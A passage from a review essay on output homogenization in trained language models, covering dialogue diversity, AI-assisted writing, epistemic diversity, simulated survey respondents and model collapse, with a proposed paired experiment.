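| DiaSynth: subtopics and personas first | 0.30 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
| Family Conversation Simulation: several agents | 0.24 | 4.13 | 3.67 |

SafeTalkCoach had an embedding distance of 0.30. The direct method had the highest distance but the lowest score from the judge. Its dialogues raised different points, but Tabarsi and colleagues show with examples that they followed nearly the same pattern each time. A researcher who relied on embeddings alone would therefore have chosen the method whose conversations were most alike in form. The direct method's dialogues also contained the most contradictions between neighbouring turns, 18% compared with 6% for SafeTalkCoach.

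The judge's scores aren't a reliable standard either. The win rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably only about 15 comparisons per pair of methods. The highest-scoring method wrote parent turns about three times as long as SafeTalkCoach's, and longer turns have room for more strategies. No real family conversations were available for comparison.

SafeTalkCoach gets some of its variety from outside the language model. At each turn, a program draws a random number around a level that depends on how well the parent has just spoken, and that number determines how willing the child is to talk. The judge found the dialogues less diverse when Tabarsi and colleagues removed this component, the scenarios, or the parent's plan. The random number does some of what a real second person would do, because the model alone no longer determines the child's mood.

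*A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), a project on spoken conversation, separates content from form more clearly. It describes a system in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes scripts that specify who speaks, who interrupts and who only murmurs agreement. In one scenario, about people who laugh while they talk, the model wrote 45 conversations with no interruptions. When the prompt included patterns from earlier conversations and an instruction not to repeat them, the model wrote another 45 conversations, which contained 46 interruptions. The Vendi score for structure rose from 4.3 to 7.1, though the conversations also became longer.

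The same project tried verbalized sampling, which asks for several outputs with their probabilities, on conversations about one fixed topic. The Vendi score for meaning rose from 2.3 to 3.8, but the order of conversational moves stayed as uniform as before. The scenario was ordinary back-and-forth talk, which leaves little room for structural variety. Tabarsi and colleagues note that earlier work on verbalized sampling had found more variety in simulated dialogue, but mainly in the wording and content of individual responses. In stories, the method clearly produced new plots, though perhaps not ones that read as if different authors had written them. In conversations, it seems to vary what people say more readily than how they deal with each other.

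### Whether speakers keep their own voices

Most of these measures treat a dialogue as one text or follow a single speaker through it, so they can't show whether two speakers sound different. The debates provide some indirect evidence. When Nguyen and colleagues told the five copies to be an economist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a doctor and a historian, the copies' answers differed more at first than those of identical copies, but converged at about the same rate.

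Answers converged more slowly when the copies were told how to think than when they were given job titles. In this version, the copies had to reason analytically, emotionally, critically, practically or by analogy, and the prompt repeated this in every round. Convergence was slower still when each copy also read only the two answers least like its own. With both changes, the Vendi score for Qwen's scientific ideas rose from 2.47 to 3.04, with a small drop in quality. The job titles and the styles of thought differ in more than one respect, so it isn't clear whether the styles themselves or the repeated reminders slowed the convergence. No one tested whether a reader could tell from a single paragraph whether the economist or the lawyer had written it.

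Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, gave each speaker its own model. A farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussed land use for ten rounds, and three other characters discussed schools. On one question about land, only 19% of turns opposed the previous turn, although the roles had conflicting interests. A prompt that made each speaker first list the arguments and points of conflict raised this to 27%. The same kind of prompt lowered the share from 25% to 9% on a question about schools. How much speakers disagree can therefore depend on the instructions and the topic as well as on the models.

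Bo and colleagues also measured how close each turn was to the description of its speaker's role. This doesn't establish that the speakers are distinct, because a farmer's and a conservationist's remarks about the same farmland may both be close to the farmer's description. To show that the speakers differ, one has to compare each turn with every speaker's description or ask readers who is talking.

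### Which results bear on training

These comparisons are between assistants and people, or between different ways of running assistants. They show that conversations can be formulaic, but not that training the models as assistants made them formulaic. The experiment with rewards for new tactics compares models before and after training, but that training was meant to increase variety.

The coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues ran is more relevant because it compares a trained model with its base model on the user's turn. Training had given this second speaker some of the Assistant's preferences. But the test concerns a single word in a conversation about harm, and most fictional speakers never face such a choice.

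### A paired test

To find out whether training costs dialogue more than single-voice text, researchers would need to measure both in the same models. The published stages of OLMo 3 would be suitable. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Choose 50 topics and two characters, such as the keeper and the inspector.
2. Have every version of the model write monologues by each character and dialogues between them, on the same topics and with the same total number of words.
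3. Give every version the same kind of prompt, a few short sample scripts by different human writers, since base models don't reliably follow instructions. Change the samples often, because they can themselves produce a favourite answer.
4. Discard incoherent texts by the same rule for all versions, and report how many there were.
5. Measure variety across the monologues and across the dialogues, both in wording and meaning and in the order of moves.
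6. Remove the names and ask readers which character is speaking, in the monologues and in the dialogues.

In half the dialogues, both characters should hold the same opinion. Otherwise readers could identify the inspector just because he wants to close the lighthouse. Readers who guess at random will be right half the time. If readers make equal numbers of mistakes about each character, 75% correct corresponds to 0.19 bits of information per turn about who is speaking, and 90% to 0.53 bits.

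The table gives three invented results for a trained model whose base model scored 8, 8, 85% and 85%. The first two columns are effective numbers of different texts.

| Result | Monologues | Dialogues | Characters identified in monologues | Characters identified in dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 85% | 85% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 85% | 55% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 55% | 55% |

In result A, dialogues have become more repetitive than monologues, but the characters still have distinct voices. In result B, the model can still write as either character alone but blends them when they talk to each other. In result C, the model no longer distinguishes the characters in either monologue or dialogue, so the loss is not specific to dialogue.

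Result B would leave two possible causes: one model writes both parts, or speakers adapt to what they read. Researchers could test which is responsible by having a separate copy of the model write each character, with private instructions for each copy. If readers could tell the characters apart again, the single writer would have been the cause. If they still couldn't, adaptation would be the more likely cause.

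Testing the benefit of a human partner is harder. Researchers could give every version of the model the same opening from a recorded human conversation and collect many versions of the next reply. They couldn't use the rest of the recording, because the person's next words answered a different reply. Zhan and colleagues excluded replies to recorded conversations from their measure of stickiness, because a reply that follows someone else's earlier turns doesn't show how a model follows its own. A full comparison would need people to talk with each version live, without knowing which one they had.

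## Consequences for writers, simulated populations and later models

Narrowed output has effects beyond the conversations in which it appears, because people write with a model's help, researchers use models in place of survey respondents, and developers train new models on text that older ones generated. Losing perspectives would do harm in all three cases. It is less clear whether losing other variety, such as having fewer plots or proofs, would do the same harm if every perspective survived.

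### Stories and essays written with help

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered help.

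| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suited to its readers and publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Similarity here is the cosine between a story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Among people who wrote alone, similarity scores spanned 8.1 points, so help raised similarity by about a tenth of that range. The ratings improved most for writers who scored low on a separate creativity test and hardly changed for those who scored high. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from the help while the collection becomes less varied.

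Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, also compared two kinds of model. They hired 38 writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with OpenAI's base model davinci, and a third with text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback. When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five continuations that the writer could accept, edit or ignore. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it. Another model then reduced every essay to a list of key points.

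| | Alone | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |

The values in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but the order was the same at all four cut-offs. Only text-davinci-003 made a statistically significant difference. Its five suggestions were more alike than davinci's, while the text the writers wrote themselves was as varied as before. The result fits the view that training as an assistant causes the narrowing, but the two models have different base models, which may explain part of the gap, as in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of the same pair.

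Neither experiment tested whether the texts had fewer implied authors. Loss of variety alone harms readers of a whole anthology, since a hundred lighthouse stories with one plot are tedious even if each seems to have a different author. A writer can also lose his own voice. If a trade-union pamphleteer takes a third of his essay from a model that writes in an even tone, the essay may no longer sound like him, even if it makes a point that nobody else makes.

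Most later research also finds that variety falls. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimated from only six measurements that AI help lowers the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4, both now old, were less diverse than people's ideas in all five datasets. The difference ranged from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, so its size must depend heavily on the task and the study design.

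The stage at which the model joins in also seems to matter. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain of contributors who planned, drafted, reviewed and revised them. Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less diverse. The team then gave one role in an AI chain to a person. A human planner raised diversity and kept the creativity ratings at the AI level, and the planner's effect lasted through the later AI stages. A human reviser also raised diversity but lowered creativity, while a human drafter or reviewer had much less effect on diversity. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports something similar for metaphors. Writers from different language backgrounds produced a more varied collection,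 but with AI help they kept this advantage only when they still came up with the ideas themselves.

A human planner chooses the plot, but the model still writes the sentences. As with verbalized sampling, the plots may therefore become more varied without the stories seeming to come from different authors.

Some evidence suggests that the traces of individual writers fade too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that having a model rewrite researchers' abstracts weakened the signs of each author's native language. It treats this result as an upper bound, because many researchers don't use models for writing and others use them only for parts of a text. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved closer to American scientific writing after the release of ChatGPT, but only by 0.2% to 0.5%, depending on the field.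 Signs of a native language are part of a writer's voice, but they don't express a view on the subject, and losing them may do very little harm to a physics paper.

Claims that whole websites have become more uniform need particular care. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments in another changed far less. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), Liu and Shu tested this result by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed all information about topic, author and date but still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. The conservatives' comments had been getting shorter and then stopped, and the embedding model gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless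 of topic. Liu and Shu still regard Doshi and Hauser's effect as genuine, and they show that one common correction to embeddings would wrongly reverse it.

### Facts, proofs and policies

When people ask models for information, the loss may have nothing to do with authors. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish the range of valid answers a model offers, which they call epistemic diversity, from the range of groups it represents. In ten attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models they tested gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page. A student who sees only one proof misses techniques that could solve other problems, even though nobody would call a second proof a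 different perspective.

Representing every group doesn't guarantee a wide range of answers either. A model could quote a keeper, a shipowner and a tax campaigner but include only one fact from each, leaving out most of what they know.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the range of factual claims in answers from 27 models. The study used 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, for each of 155 topics. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The diversity score is the effective number of different claims.

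A sample of fixed size would make the more diverse models look worse than they are, because it misses more of their rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the share of the model's claims that belong to groups already found:

coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

where n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with one claim and f₂ the number with two. If 1,000 claims include 200 that occur once and 50 groups of two, the coverage is 80%. They then cut the models' samples down to equal coverage before comparing them.

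In three of the four model families, newer releases generally made more varied claims than older ones. But the top 40 pages of a Google search on each topic had more variety than any model, with an effective number of 3,110 claims compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models search results increased the variety of their claims, and large models made less varied claims than small ones.

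The improvement over time can be consistent with evidence that models have become more alike, because the two measurements differ. Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different requests. A model that adapts more closely to each request could score as more varied on this measure while still repeating itself when given the same prompt. The score also counts false claims, and Wright and colleagues say it should be read alongside factual accuracy.

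One of their results bears more directly on perspective. For topics tied to a particular country, they matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country is thus more likely to get the account English speakers wrote.

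In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked at which ideas training removes. They asked base and trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, in 64 wordings with 50 answers each, and sorted the keywords into 48 topics. Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing were about 45 times higher in the large trained models than in the smaller base models, a change that would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, training made models favour worker retraining and a universal basic income, while the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22, which would take a topic from 10% of answers to 0.5%.

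Mentioning a topic doesn't show which side a writer takes, since someone can bring up landlords to defend them. But if only certain kinds of author raise a topic, its disappearance suggests that those authors are disappearing from the output too. The losses might be smaller in ordinary use, because many of the prompts asked for one best solution in a single sentence. A longer answer could lead with renewable energy and still discuss other solutions.

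### Surveys and simulated populations

Some researchers give a model a series of personas and treat its answers as a survey. These answers need to match the spread of real opinions as well as the average. Suppose that half of all keepers rate a pension proposal 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. If every simulated keeper answers 3, the average is correct, but the simulation shows agreement where the real keepers are sharply divided.

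Too little spread also makes chance differences look real. Suppose the average ratings of two groups of 400 people differ by 0.1. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference is only 1.2 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. If the simulated ratings have half that spread, the same difference is 2.4 standard errors and looks significant. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's answers had averages close to those in a large American election survey but varied less, and that statistical relationships in the simulated data often differed from the real ones.

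In a simulation of social behaviour, a few unusual people can determine the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a strike. Suppose each of 100 keepers will join a strike once a certain number of others have, and that number is different for each keeper, from 0 to 99. The keeper with a threshold of 0 walks out alone, the keeper with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all 100 are on strike. If a model gives every keeper the average threshold of about 50, nobody walks out.

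Adding random variation could correct the spread of answers to each question without making the simulated people realistic. Suppose that half the real keepers want a pension and distrust their employer, while the other half trust the employer and want no pension. A model that draws the two answers independently gets an even split on both questions, but a quarter of its keepers want the pension and trust the employer, which no real keeper does. Simulated populations therefore depend on perspectives more than the other uses do, because a perspective makes one person's answers fit together. The people that Murthy and colleagues simulated had a similar fault, because their answers varied without forming the distinct groups that real people form.

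Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that current training makes two faults likely when a prompt gives a model a social identity. Text about a group often comes from outsiders, and training data rarely record who wrote what, so the model may answer as outsiders imagine the group would. Training also rewards likely answers, which hides differences within the group. Wang and colleagues compared four models with human participants in studies covering 3,200 people and 16 identities, and found both faults. Changing how they queried the models reduced the faults but didn't remove them.

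Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes two harms that can follow: erasure, in which a group hardly appears unless a prompt asks for it, and stereotyping, in which the group appears but always in the same few roles. Erasure corresponds roughly to dominance, and stereotyping to unresponsiveness. Asking for the missing group can correct erasure but reveal stereotyping.

Making a model's outputs more varied overall may not help the groups that need it most. *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that some outputs are rare because society has kept certain people out of the written record, and that researchers may not know what to look for. Rios-Sialer also proves, within his formal framework, that the change that most increases diversity isn't the one that most helps underrepresented groups. The paper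 contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the two aims conflict in practice.

The best-known success used much more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave a model each transcript. The simulated people reproduced their counterparts' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the counterparts reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This shows that a trained model can follow a detailed perspective when given one, but not that the model already contains those perspectives, and researchers still have to interview people.

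### Training on generated text

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where models write a growing share of the text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. The models got worse over the generations. They call this model collapse and argue that the rarest parts of the data distribution disappear first. Unlike mode collapse, model collapse happens across a succession of models.

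Chance alone can remove a rare voice. If a share p of a model's texts are in that voice and a developer collects n of the model's texts at random, the probability that none of them is in that voice is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of the voice | Absent from 1,000 texts | Absent from 1 million texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 2 in a billion | practically never |
| 0.0005 | 61% | practically never |
| 0.00000024 | 99.98% | 78% |

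The first two shares are the pamphleteer's before and after sharpening by typicality bias. At his original share, a sample of 1,000 texts will almost certainly include at least one of his, but after one sharpening it will probably include none. Real training sets are much larger, and a million texts would still contain about 500 of his. The danger is that the next model may learn the sharpened proportions and then be sharpened the same way, which would reduce his share to about one in four million, the third row of the table. Even a million texts would then probably include none of his, and later models could not learn his voice from them.

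This assumes that each generation learns only from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original human text at every step. A sample of 100 human texts and 900 sharpened ones would leave out the pamphleteer about 8% of the time instead of 61%. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing them. Error kept growing when the data were replaced but stayed within a limit when they accumulated.

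That reply is convincing about overall error but less so about rare voices. If nine equal batches of generated text join one batch of human text, the pamphleteer's share of the pool falls from 2% to about 0.25%, even if it never reaches zero. Developers can counter this by giving human text extra weight, if they can still identify it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) names another protection in its title. A voice that one model has lost may survive in another, unless all the models have the same bias against it.

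Padmakumar and He warn that essays written with a model could feed the same loop. Their data are mildly reassuring, since the writers' contributions stayed as varied as before. But the study covered only single interactions, and people might write differently with repeated use.

The formula is the same whether p is the share of outputs with a particular voice, plot or spelling mistake. Training on generated data can therefore reduce variety unrelated to perspectives. Whether the loss is harmful depends on what disappears; a later model is better off without the spelling mistake, for instance.

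*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2025) models a related process among people. They can learn from the full range of knowledge at full cost or use a cheaper AI system that covers only the centre of that range. What they learn adds up to public knowledge. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on the AI system left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. Knowledge collapse isn't inevitable in the model, because people who expect rare knowledge to be valuable still pay for it.

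The comparison with web search supports Peterson's assumption that AI systems offer a narrower range than older sources. Models' claims have become more varied, which suggests that the gap can shrink, but Wright and colleagues point out that search results can broaden a model's answers only as long as people still write the pages. As with the proofs, harm can occur even if no perspective is lost, because forgetting a fact is a loss regardless of who would have stated it.

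### When uniform answers are better

Some of the variety that training removes is not worth keeping. Dhingra argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task. If a model gives different answers to a question about the capital of France, at most one is right. A model should refuse to help with a weapon however the user words the request. A company whose chatbot gives customers conflicting answers may be breaking the rules of its industry. Some questions need both uniformity and variety. If someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the facts about doses and drug interactions should be the same every time, but the answer should cover several kinds of treatment.

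Researchers who warn about narrowing accept much of this. Peter and colleagues say that maximising diversity could bring back toxic views, and Kirsten and colleagues note that the standard answer is often the useful one. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, GPT-4's ideas also helped writers with low creativity scores write better stories, a benefit to weigh against the slightly smaller variety across the stories as a group.

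These are good reasons for removing particular outputs, but they don't justify narrowing a model's whole range of outputs. Suppose abusive stories and the pamphleteer's stories each make up 2% of a model's output. Training that favours typical text suppresses both, whereas a reward that penalises only abuse wouldn't affect the pamphleteer's. Actual rewards are less precise. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English, though a dialect isn't harmful. Developers would also have to decide which views count as harmful. Peter and colleagues suggest defining harm separately for each context, such as climate policy or children's education, but acknowledge that this doesn't settle who has the authority to decide.
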